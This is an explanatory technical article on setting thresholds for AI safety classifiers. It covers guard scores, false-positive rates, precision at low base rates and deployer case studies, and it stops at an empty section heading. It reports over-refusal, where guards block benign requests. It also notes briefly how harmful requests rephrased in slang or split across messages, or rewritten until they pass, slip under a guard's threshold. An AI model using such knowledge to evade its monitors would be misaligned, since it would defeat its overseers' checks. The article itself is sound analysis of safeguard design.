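# Setting thresholds for AI safety classifiers when harmful requests are rarer, or differ, in deployment

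## Scores, thresholds and error rates

A guard model, or safety classifier, is a program that scores requests to an AI system, or the system's responses, for harm. The deployer picks a threshold, and the guard flags every item that scores at or above it. A flag might block the request, send it to a weaker model or send it to a human reviewer. Deployers usually choose the threshold on a benchmark, a labelled test set in which a large share of the items are harmful. They then apply that threshold to real traffic, where few items are harmful and people write about other subjects, often in other languages. The results can be quite different from those on the benchmark.

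Many guards are language models. Older moderation tools, such as the Perspective API, score online posts and comments. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that such tools suit chatbots badly, partly because none of them separates the risk posed by users, who mostly ask for things, from the risk posed by the AI, which mostly provides them. They instead fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on labelled prompts and responses. The guard's instructions include the list of harm categories, so a deployer can try a different policy by editing the text. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) and IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) describe guards that work in broadly the same way.

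### Where a guard sits and what a flag does

A guard on the request side can act before the main model has written anything, which saves the computation needed to generate an answer. But the request is only indirect evidence of harm, since somebody who asks how a poison works may get a harmless paragraph of chemistry back. A guard on the response side scores the text that would reach the user. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, call these two jobs prompt classification and response classification. One reason they give for having a separate guard is that it can still work after a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, has succeeded against the main model.

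A classifier that screens requests can check much more than the user's last message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag. For screening responses, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), which would let a deployer stop an answer partway through.

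A deployer can also look for harm in logged conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. Some misuse shows up only this way. For example, ten thousand political posts from the same account may be an influence operation, even though any one of them would be unremarkable. The drawback is that the answer has already gone out by the time anybody reads the log, so the deployer can only issue a warning or close the account.

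In live traffic, a flag can trigger several responses. When someone sends Opus 5.5 a dual-use virology request, Anthropic's system reruns it on the less capable Opus 5 and tells the user. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. For GPT-5.6 models, an OpenAI help page describes an additional automated check after a flag, during which the user can wait or retry on a weaker model. OpenAI says that seeing a notice of this check does not by itself mean it has found a violation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes thresholds for suspicious activity across a customer's traffic. If activity exceeds them, the whole organisation can temporarily lose access. If the customer gives each end user an identifier, OpenAI can cut off an individual user instead, after human review and warnings.

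Refusing, blocking or downgrading a legitimate request is over-refusal, whichever of these mechanisms does it.

### How a language model's answer becomes a score

Llama Guard answers each query with the word "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories violated if there are any. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the guard's score comes from those probabilities. The usual method takes the two label tokens, ignores all the others, and rescales the pair so that they sum to one:

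$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{unsafe}) + p(\text{safe})}$$

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.45, "safe" 0.30, and other tokens the remaining 0.25. The score is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 0.60. Liu and colleagues call this step re-normalization and write it in terms of logits, the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities.

Guards calculate this score in different ways, so their scores for the same item can differ. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* uses the first token's probability as the "unsafe" probability without mentioning any rescaling. In the example that would give 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass the item, although it would flag the rescaled score. (A guard trained to answer with one of two words usually puts little probability on anything else, so the gap should normally be smaller than this.) *Granite Guardian* looks at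 the most likely tokens, adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "Yes" and of "No", and compares the two totals. *ShieldGemma* has two adjustable constants in its formula. One is a temperature, and values above 1 move scores towards 0.5, so that at a temperature of 2 a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67. The other is a small amount added to both labels, which also moves scores towards 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 in one guard's documentation is therefore a poor guide to setting the threshold for another.

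In *Tutorial*, on the Hugging Face forum, LuisVasquezBSC noticed that Llama Guard 3 writes white space before its verdict, so code that reads the first token reads the wrong one. The fix is to supply the white space and then look up the probability of "unsafe", whichever word the model writes. With this fix, an exchange about how to "kill a process in Linux" scores about 0.00004.

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that 80% of items scored 0.8 are harmful. Making scores match frequencies in this way is called probability calibration, and a threshold can work without it.

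### From a score to a decision

The simplest rule flags an item if its score is at least the threshold. If the guard outputs the more likely of its two words, the threshold is effectively 0.5 on the rescaled score. A deployer who uses the score itself can choose a different threshold. A lower threshold is always stricter. *FlexGuard* (2026), whose guard scores risk from 0 to 100, suggests 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose.

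Some guards produce a score for each category of harm. Inan and colleagues reduce these scores to one by taking the highest, so an item counts as harmful if any category's score exceeds the threshold. If all categories share a threshold, adding a category can create flags but never remove any.

A deployer can use more than one threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) sets two on the request's score. The guard blocks a request that scores above the upper threshold and sends one that scores below the lower threshold to the main model with no further check. For a request in between, the main model writes an answer, and the guard scores the answer and blocks it at 0.50 or more. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for the Bangla language that can refuse a prompt, send it to review or allow it. The guard refuses a prompt with an unsafe score of at least 0.43. It sends any other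 prompt to review if the classifier's uncertainty (one minus the probability of its most likely label) is at least 0.45, and allows the rest.

Guards that score each token need a rule for combining the scores into one decision, because a 500-token response has 500 scores. *HaloGuard 2.0* explains that a single threshold applied to every token flags isolated spikes, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores cannot flag a harmful answer shorter than that run. Its guard therefore flags a response when one token scores very high or when two consecutive tokens score above a lower threshold. Any such rule has more chances to wrongly flag a long response than a short one, so typical response length also needs to match between testing and deployment.

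### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A hypothetical guard that catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 2% of benign ones runs on a benchmark of 2,000 requests, half of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Benign | 20 (false positives) | 980 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Total | 920 | 1,080 | 2,000 |

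The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Each is calculated within one row of the table. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is calculated within a column, and here it is 900 of 920, or about 98%. Because that column includes both harmful and benign items, precision depends on how many of each are in the benchmark. The share of all items that are harmful is the base rate, or prevalence, which is 50% on this benchmark. Confusing the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong is probably the most common mistake in the subject. On this balanced benchmark the two are close (2% and 2.2%), which makes the mistake harder to notice.

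A threshold's operating point is the pair of rates it gives on a particular dataset, here 90% and 2%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) applies this idea to a threshold that stays fixed while the model around it changes, and explicitly distinguishes the operating point from probability calibration.

Raising the threshold usually lowers both the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives an example with ten positive items (harmful ones, for a guard) and ten negative. At a threshold of 0.5, seven positives and three negatives score above the threshold, so the true-positive rate is 70% and the false-positive rate is 30%. At 0.65, the rates are 60% and 10%. A deployer with a false-positive budget of 10%, the highest false-positive rate it will accept, could use 0.65 but would miss one more harmful item in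 ten than at 0.5. Plotting the two rates against each other for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve.

The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores above a randomly drawn benign one. Flach's twenty items make 100 such pairs, and the harmful item scores higher in 80 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a guard can keep a high AUROC while its existing threshold stops catching harmful items. For example, halving all twenty scores keeps every pair in the same order and leaves the AUROC at 0.80, but the highest score is now 0.49 and a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. In this case, a threshold of 0.325 restores exactly the rates that 0.65 gave before. Choosing a new threshold from deployment data is threshold resetting. Papers sometimes call it "recalibration", a word they also use for probability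 calibration, which is a different task.

### What can change between benchmark and deployment

As Flach notes, the true-positive rate at a given threshold is the proportion of positive (harmful) items that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the same proportion for negative (benign) items. A shift in traffic can therefore change the true-positive rate at that threshold only by changing the scores of harmful items, and the false-positive rate only by changing the scores of benign items. The ratio of harmful to benign items affects neither rate.

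A company might build a test set for its coding assistant from its own logs, taking 1,000 requests for working exploits and 1,000 ordinary programming questions. In live traffic, perhaps one request in a thousand asks for an exploit. Requests of each kind look the same as they did in the test set, but the base rate of exploit requests has fallen from 50% to 0.1%. A change in the base rate alone is called label shift. The guard still catches 90% of the exploit requests and flags 2% of the rest, and its AUROC is unchanged. Its precision falls because benign requests now far outnumber harmful ones, so a larger share of the flagged requests are false positives.

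Users of a hospital tool ask about fatal doses, infected wounds and suicidal patients for good reasons, but a guard trained on general chat may well give these questions high scores. This benign-traffic shift raises the false-positive rate without changing the true-positive rate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms among the everyday questions that the company's deliberately broad biology classifier had been catching. A benign-traffic shift can also lower the false-positive rate. If a benchmark's benign examples closely resemble harmful requests, a guard on a payroll helpdesk will probably raise fewer false alarms than the benchmark suggested.

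In a chat app for teenagers, harmful messages may take unfamiliar forms. A threat or a request for drugs might be written in slang or emoji, or split across six short messages, none of them alarming alone. The classifier then gives these messages lower scores, so the true-positive rate falls. The false-positive rate would stay the same if only the harmful messages changed, but harmless messages usually differ too, since teenagers also write those in slang and often exaggerate about dying, as in "dying of embarrassment".

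Precision and the number of flags can change in all three cases. Flags might suddenly double because attackers have arrived or because a hospital has signed up.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether the true-positive and false-positive rates stay constant when the base rate changes. In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, Webb and Ting (2005) warned against assuming this when a class contains subclasses that grow or shrink at different speeds. For example, if a guard model catches 95% of requests for malware and 70% of requests for help with fraud, its true-positive rate is 90% when malware makes up 80% of harmful traffic and fraud the rest. If those shares are reversed, the rate falls to 75%, even though requests of each kind look the same as before. Webb and Ting extended the warning to cases where the class depends causally on the attributes.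 This seems to apply to guard models too, since whether a request counts as harmful is determined by applying a written policy to its text.

*A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) answered that the objection applies mainly to one of two general types of domain, and that the rates can be expected to hold in the other. For a guard, whether they hold depends largely on where the test set came from. The coding company's test set satisfies label shift by construction, at least while its logs stay typical, but a public benchmark assembled from other people's prompts isn't guaranteed to.

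## What a false-positive rate means when harmful requests are rare

Under label shift, the true-positive and false-positive rates stay put when the base rate falls, so a deployer who knows both can calculate what precision to expect in live traffic. Write π for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Out of N requests, πN are harmful, and the guard flags TPR × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags FPR × (1 − π)N of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

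$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the hypothetical guard, which catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 2% of benign ones, sees a million requests a day.

| Base rate | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
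| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 benign ones. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests and has a 2% false-positive rate would correctly flag 900 requests and wrongly flag 19,980, which is about 22 false flags for every correct one.

Someone who sends fifty benign requests a day can expect about one wrong flag a day in every row. The rows differ for whoever has to act on the flags. At the 50% base rate, a reviewer could confirm every flag almost without reading, while a reviewer at 0.1% would spend most of the day on false alarms.

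A precision of 4.3% can still be useful. It is 43 times the base rate, so a reviewer who reads flagged requests finds harmful ones 43 times as often as one who reads requests at random. But it is far too low to justify closing accounts automatically. The lowest precision a deployer can accept depends on what happens to flagged requests and how much harm each kind of error causes.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to how many harmful requests arrive. If the base rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, harmful requests increase tenfold, but daily flags rise only from 20,088 to 20,880.

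### The likelihood ratio

The formula is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 0.1% means one harmful request for every 999 benign ones, so before the guard has looked at a request, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 999. These are the prior odds. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives the odds that a flagged request is harmful:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

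The likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, is how many times more likely the guard is to flag a harmful request than a benign one. For the hypothetical guard, it is 0.90/0.02, or 45. A flag raises the odds that a request is harmful from 1:999 to 45:999, which again gives a probability of 45/(45 + 999), or 4.3%.

Catching more harmful requests is valuable in itself, but it would raise the guard's precision very little compared with flagging fewer benign ones. If the guard caught every harmful request and still flagged 2% of benign ones, its likelihood ratio would be 50 and its precision 4.8%. If it still caught 90% of harmful requests but flagged only 1% of benign ones, the ratio would be 90 and the precision 8.3%.

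The same calculation can give the false-positive rate needed for a target share of correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the odds that a flagged request is harmful must be even, so at a base rate of 0.1% the likelihood ratio has to be 999. A guard that catches 90% of harmful requests then needs a false-positive rate of at most 0.90/999, or about 0.09%, which is 22 times lower than its current 2%. Raising the threshold might achieve this, but it will usually reduce the true-positive rate too, so the false-positive rate would have to be even lower. At a threshold that catches only 60% of harmful requests, it would have to be 0.06%.

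Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, states the general version as a bound. To reach a precision of at least α at base rate π, any classifier needs

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Pollanen examines the risk scores that US courts use before trial, a period in which 2% to 5% of defendants are typically re-arrested for a violent offence. At a base rate of 3%, a score needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for a "high risk" label to be right half the time. By Pollanen's reading of the published evidence, current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. Guards use better classifiers, but the events they detect are rarer. A guard would need a ratio of 8,991 for 90% of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%.

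"Wall" is perhaps too strong a word for this inequality when applied to guards, because it sets the likelihood ratio a guard needs but doesn't limit the ratio a guard can achieve. The inequality is Bayes' theorem rearranged, and Pollanen acknowledges that the underlying relationship is standard in epidemiology.

Pollanen also proves that recalibrating the scores can't help. The standard methods of probability calibration keep the scores in the same order, just as halving Flach's twenty scores did, so if the threshold moves with them, the guard flags the same requests and its precision stays at 4.3%. Some methods create ties, which can only reduce the choice of operating points. Choosing a different operating point or using a better guard can raise the likelihood ratio.

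A second check can also raise precision. Suppose every flagged request goes to another guard with the same true-positive and false-positive rates, and the two guards make their mistakes independently. The likelihood ratios multiply to 2,025, and precision rises to 67%, although the pair catches only 81% of harmful requests. But independence is a strong assumption. Two guards trained on similar data will probably both flag the same nurse asking about fatal doses, in which case the second adds little.

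### The base-rate fallacy in security

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting a positive result without considering how common the thing being tested for is. It is a familiar problem in medical screening for rare diseases. Stefan Axelsson brought the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which considers a system that watches a computer network for attacks. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two attacks, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack. Even if the detector caught all 20, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would add ten false alarms, so a third of its alarms would be wrong. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

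Two decades later, security researchers still hadn't fully learned this lesson. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. One of the ten is using unsuitable performance measures, which they illustrate with an artificial dataset that has a class ratio of 1 to 100. The classifier's ROC curve looks excellent, but its precision is too low for many security uses. (The hypothetical guard would have a precision of 31% at that ratio.) Another mistake is choosing a threshold on the test data. Arp and colleagues point out that even a threshold chosen from an ROC curve may be hard to reproduce in practice, because real network traffic is so diverse. The precision formula doesn't correct for this problem, which is separate from the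 base rate.

### What ROC curves, precision-recall curves and F1 hide

An ROC curve contains only true-positive and false-positive rates, so label shift leaves it unchanged. This makes the curve easy to carry from one deployment to another, but it also means the curve doesn't show how many benign requests there are. On an axis from 0 to 100%, false-positive rates of 2% and 0.09% are both close to the left edge, yet at a base rate of 0.1% and a true-positive rate of 90%, the first gives a precision of 4.3% and the second gives 50%. The AUROC is even less helpful because it covers the whole axis, including false-positive rates of 30% or 60% that hardly any deployer would accept.

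A precision-recall curve plots precision against the true-positive rate at each threshold, so the base rate affects every point on it. People often recommend these curves for rare events, which is good advice if the data has the deployment's base rate. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, a precision-recall curve makes a classifier look just as good as the ROC curve does. Flagging items at random gives a precision equal to the base rate, so the baseline precision is 50% on that benchmark and 0.1% in the live traffic. The curve also doesn't show the false-positive rate, which matters to users with benign requests, although a reader who knows the base rate can calculate it.

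A deployer can convert one curve to the other by putting the two benchmark rates at each threshold into the precision formula, along with the base rate expected in deployment, and plotting the results. This is worth doing before comparing guards, though the new curve's accuracy depends on how well the label shift assumption holds.

F1, a popular single-number score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it also changes with the base rate. A different base rate can even change which guard has the higher F1. The table below compares the original guard with a stricter one that catches 97% of harmful requests and flags 6% of benign ones.

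| Base rate | F1, guard with 90% and 2% | F1, guard with 97% and 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 7% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The stricter guard has a higher F1 than the other guard on a balanced benchmark, but a much lower one when harmful requests are rare. Neither result settles which guard to deploy, because F1 uses a fixed trade-off between precision and recall. A deployer who mostly fears missed attacks might reasonably prefer the stricter guard even when only 0.1% of requests are harmful.

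The headline number in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is an average of F1 scores. The company, which tests AI models, ran a range of guards on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and gave each dataset equal weight. One dataset, ToxicChat, consists of real prompts to a public chatbot demo, and about 7% of them are toxic. Another, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain words often found in unsafe requests. If the hypothetical guard had the same two rates on both datasets, it would score 0.83 on ToxicChat and 0.94 on XSTest only because the share of harmful prompts differs. (Its false-positive rate would probably be higher on XSTest, because the safe prompts there are meant to provoke false alarms.) The average of these scores doesn't correspond to any particular deployment.

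Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, and lets readers switch between datasets. Recall and specificity are the most useful figures for a deployer, who can combine them with its own base rate. However, the benchmark is less useful for choosing a threshold, because it turns every guard's answer into "safe" or "unsafe" and so measures each guard at only one operating point. A guard that looks too strict at that point might do well with a higher threshold. NVIDIA, whose guards are in the comparison, was a partner in the project, although Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent.

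These datasets are also too small to confirm the low false-positive rates needed when harm is rare. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so a single mistake gives a false-positive rate of 0.4%, more than four times the 0.09% that the hypothetical guard needs. A guard with a true rate of 0.09% would most likely make no mistakes on 250 ordinary prompts, but so would many guards with a rate several times higher. ToxicChat's test set has roughly 4,700 benign prompts. A guard with a rate of 0.09% would wrongly flag about four of them, and chance alone could easily double or halve that number.

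### How rare harmful requests are

The share of harmful items varies widely between benchmarks. It is 44% in XSTest and fairly close to half in WildGuardTest, the third dataset in the Artificial Analysis comparison. In OpenAI's public moderation test set, it is about 30%. ToxicChat has by far the lowest share of the four, at 7%, and even there the hypothetical guard would have a precision of 77%.

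Estimates for live traffic are harder to find, and they differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a dataset of a million conversations from a public chatbot site, reported that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of them. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of conversations from a free chatbot service, found that at least one of two automatic classifiers marked more than 10% of user messages as toxic. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. If these were the base rates for the hypothetical guard, its precision would be 83% at 10%, 70% at 5% and 2.2% at 0.05%.

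These estimates don't really measure the same thing. A free public demo attracts people who want to see what they can make a chatbot say, and a company's internal assistant presumably doesn't. "Toxic" covers a lot of rude or sexual text that many deployers would allow. OpenAI's figure is for a single sensitive subject, and a message about suicide is often a plea for help. The rate also depends on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, three times its figure for messages.

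The first two estimates also come from classifiers, so false positives inflate them. The hypothetical guard flags 2.09% of traffic at a base rate of 0.1%, so counting every flagged request as harmful would overestimate the base rate 21-fold. Human labels on a random sample avoid this problem, but they are expensive when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 requests contains about ten harmful ones. If reviewers found exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which would put the guard's expected precision between 2% and 7.5%.

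The 0.1% base rate in the running example is only a plausible round number for an ordinary deployment. The actual rate could be ten times lower for a payroll helpdesk or ten times higher for a public demo, so a deployer is better off calculating precision for a range of base rates than trusting one.

### OpenAI's image classifier

Sometimes a deployer can compare two guards without knowing the base rate. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026).

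Suppose the old tool makes F flags, of which T are correct. Its precision is T/F. The new classifier makes 0.52F flags, and T are still correct, so its precision is

$$\frac{T}{0.52F} = 1.92 \times \frac{T}{F}$$

This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but that statement expresses the same finding, so it adds no evidence. The calculation doesn't include the base rate because both tools processed the same images.

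The comparison doesn't show the precision or how far the false-positive rate fell. Precision could have risen from 1% to 1.9%, or from 50% to 96%. If 4% of the old tool's flags were correct, 96 of every 100 were false, and the new classifier cuts those 96 to 48, or by half. If 40% were correct, false flags fall from 60 to 12, or by 80%. Either way, fewer flags help the people who review these images, because false flags take work to check and correct ones are distressing to look at.

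OpenAI released the classifier with a model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance and limits. The card separates offline from online evaluation and includes a part on understanding precision in the online one (OpenAI, 2026). According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision on a held-out evaluation set can be very different from precision on real traffic. ROOST makes free moderation software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, so it isn't a disinterested source, but the point follows from the formula for precision. A test set needs many abusive images to measure recall, while ordinary uploads contain very few.

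Newsroom America also lists quite different results reported by early partners. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. SafetyKit's figure is a true-positive rate for one type of image, so it should not be included in a comparison of precision.

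The other two look more comparable. The precision of 72% at fal means odds of 2.57 to 1, and the precision of 25% at invideo means odds of 1 to 3. If the classifier had the same likelihood ratio on both platforms, the prior odds at fal would have to be 7.7 times those at invideo. A difference that large between two platforms would not be unusual, so the base rate could explain the whole gap in precision.

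There are several other possible explanations, however. The figure from fal covers only high-confidence flags, and a higher threshold normally gives higher precision on the same images. Its reviewers were confirming that an image was new CSAM, whereas invideo counted bans, and a company may decide against a ban for reasons unrelated to whether the flag was correct. The units may also differ, since one "case" could contain many images. If a platform first removes known material by matching it against a database, the classifier receives only the remaining images, which have a lower base rate and may be harder to classify.

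Precision also depends on the benign images a platform receives. A platform with many family photographs or medical images may have a higher false-positive rate than one with mostly product pictures, and its precision would then be lower even if abuse is equally common on both. Pollanen proves a similar result in a simplified model of court risk scores. If heavier policing of one group gives its members who won't reoffend longer records, the best achievable precision is lower for that group than for another with the same base rate.

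Detection rates can also depend on who is in the images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report from the card that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the false-positive rate were the same for all groups, a platform with 50% precision at the 90.3% detection rate would have about 40% precision at 61.3%. Reviewers might not notice this drop. The classifier would also miss 38.7% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, about four times the 9.7% it would miss in the group with the highest detection rate. Counting confirmed flags would not reveal this difference, because reviewers only see what the classifier has flagged.

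## Deciding how many errors of each kind to accept

Setting a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional harmful request caught. Suppose the hypothetical guard can run at three thresholds, and the middle one gives the rates used so far. On a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, the three thresholds would produce these results.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Misses a day | False flags a day | Precision |
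|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 6% | 30 | 59,940 | 1.6% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 100 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| High | 60% | 0.06% | 400 | 599 | 50% |

A deployer could choose between them by any of five rules. The rules call for different information, and they often disagree.

| Rule | What the deployer must know | When it suits | Choice here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Relative cost of the two errors, and either the base rate or calibrated scores | Rough costs are available | Middle, if a miss costs 100 false alarms |
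| False-positive budget | How benign requests in the deployment score | Nobody can price a miss | Middle for a 2% budget, high for 1% |
| Precision floor | The base rate and both error rates, or a reviewed sample of flags | A flag has harsh consequences, such as a closed account | High, for a 50% floor |
| Review capacity | How many flags reviewers can read, and how live traffic scores | People read every flag | High, for 5,000 flags a day |
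| Highest F1 | Labels for a sample with the deployment's base rate | Comparing guards on one dataset | Low on a balanced benchmark, high on live traffic |

### Lowest expected cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle: predict whichever class has the lower expected cost, given the probability of each class for that item. For a guard, let p be the probability that a request is harmful, c_FP the cost of flagging a benign request and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Passing the request costs p × c_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Flagging is cheaper when the first number is larger, which rearranges to

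$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so a request with a 98% chance of being benign is still worth flagging.

The rule treats p as a real probability, but a guard's score often isn't one. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the rule still works if items scoring above the threshold are harmful more often than the threshold value and items scoring below it are harmful less often, even if the scores are otherwise inaccurate.

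The same rule in terms of likelihood ratios makes the role of the base rate visible. The likelihood ratio here belongs to a single score: it is how many times more common that score is among harmful requests than among benign ones. (The figure of 45 for the hypothetical guard is an average over everything above its threshold, so a request that only just gets flagged has a lower ratio.) Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds gives the odds that the request is harmful, and flagging is worthwhile when those odds exceed c_FP/c_FN. The deployer should therefore flag when

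$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the likelihood ratio required to flag a request is 0.01 at a base rate of 50% and about 10 at 0.1%. On a balanced benchmark, flagging a request is therefore worthwhile even if its score is 50 times as common among benign requests as among harmful ones, while in live traffic with the 0.1% base rate, the score must be about ten times as common among harmful requests. If the guard's scores were calibrated on the balanced benchmark, the best threshold would rise from 0.01 to 0.91, even though neither the guard nor the judged harm of each error had changed.

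A rough estimate of how many false flags are as bad as one missed harmful request can be enough to choose a threshold. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 300 more harmful requests a day and adds 19,381 false flags, about 65 for each extra catch. Going from the middle to the low one catches 70 more and adds 39,960 false flags, or 571 for each extra catch. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three for a deployer who considers one miss as bad as 65 to 571 false flags, even if they can't tell whether the right number is 100 or 400.

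Uncertainty about the base rate matters as much as uncertainty about how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful request is 100 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the likelihood ratio required to flag a request is about 1 when 1% of requests are harmful and about 100 when 0.01% are. Flores and colleagues weight errors by how bad they are and average a classifier's performance over a range of plausible base rates, which seems wiser than optimising for a single guess.

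c_FN is easy to get wrong. Flores and colleagues also give a more general threshold that includes the value of correct decisions. In that version, the relevant cost is how much worse it is to pass a harmful request than to flag it. If the person can rephrase the request until it gets through, or find the answer in a library, a flag prevents little harm, so c_FN is small even when the harm itself would be severe.

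### A false-positive budget

Many deployers don't know how much harm a missed request does, but they can say how often they are willing to flag harmless requests by mistake. They can then choose the threshold that catches as many harmful requests as possible within that limit. This is Neyman–Pearson classification, which caps one kind of error and minimises the other. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, contrasts it with the cost-sensitive approach, which requires a cost for each kind of error and sets no explicit limit on either.

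Capping one kind of error and weighing misses against false alarms both lead to the same form of rule. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2011) sets out the lemma behind the first approach. In its usual form, the best rule under a cap flags every item whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, which is set to use up the budget. The second approach also flags items above a constant, but sets it from the base rate and the relative weight of the two errors. A deployer who chooses the middle threshold to meet a 2% budget is therefore acting as if one miss were as bad as somewhere between 65 and 571 false alarms. Working out this implied weight lets the deployer check whether anyone would defend it.

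Under label shift, a budget threshold can stay the same when harmful requests become rarer, but the deployer then gets the same number of false alarms while catching fewer harmful requests. At a base rate of 0.01%, the middle threshold produces 222 false flags for each correct one.

The size of the cap is also a judgement. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the usual 0.05 in hypothesis testing as a longstanding convention, which would allow a guard that screens a million requests a day to wrongly flag nearly 50,000 of them. Capping one kind of error also doesn't limit the other. A deployer could instead cap misses and minimise false alarms, which may appeal for dangerous subjects. But a cap on misses is harder to check than a cap on false alarms, because benign traffic is plentiful, while the miss rate has to be estimated from the deployer's collection of harmful requests,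 and attackers may write quite different ones.

A false-positive cap of 2% is easy to exceed by accident if the threshold is set so that exactly 2% of a sample of benign requests score above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) warn in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* that classifiers chosen this way are likely to have true error rates well above the cap, because a sample's error rate varies by chance. Their algorithm, which works with any scoring classifier, ranks the benign scores and picks one as the threshold, high enough that the true rate stays under the cap with a probability the user chooses. A lower cap requires more benign examples.

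### Precision floors and review capacity

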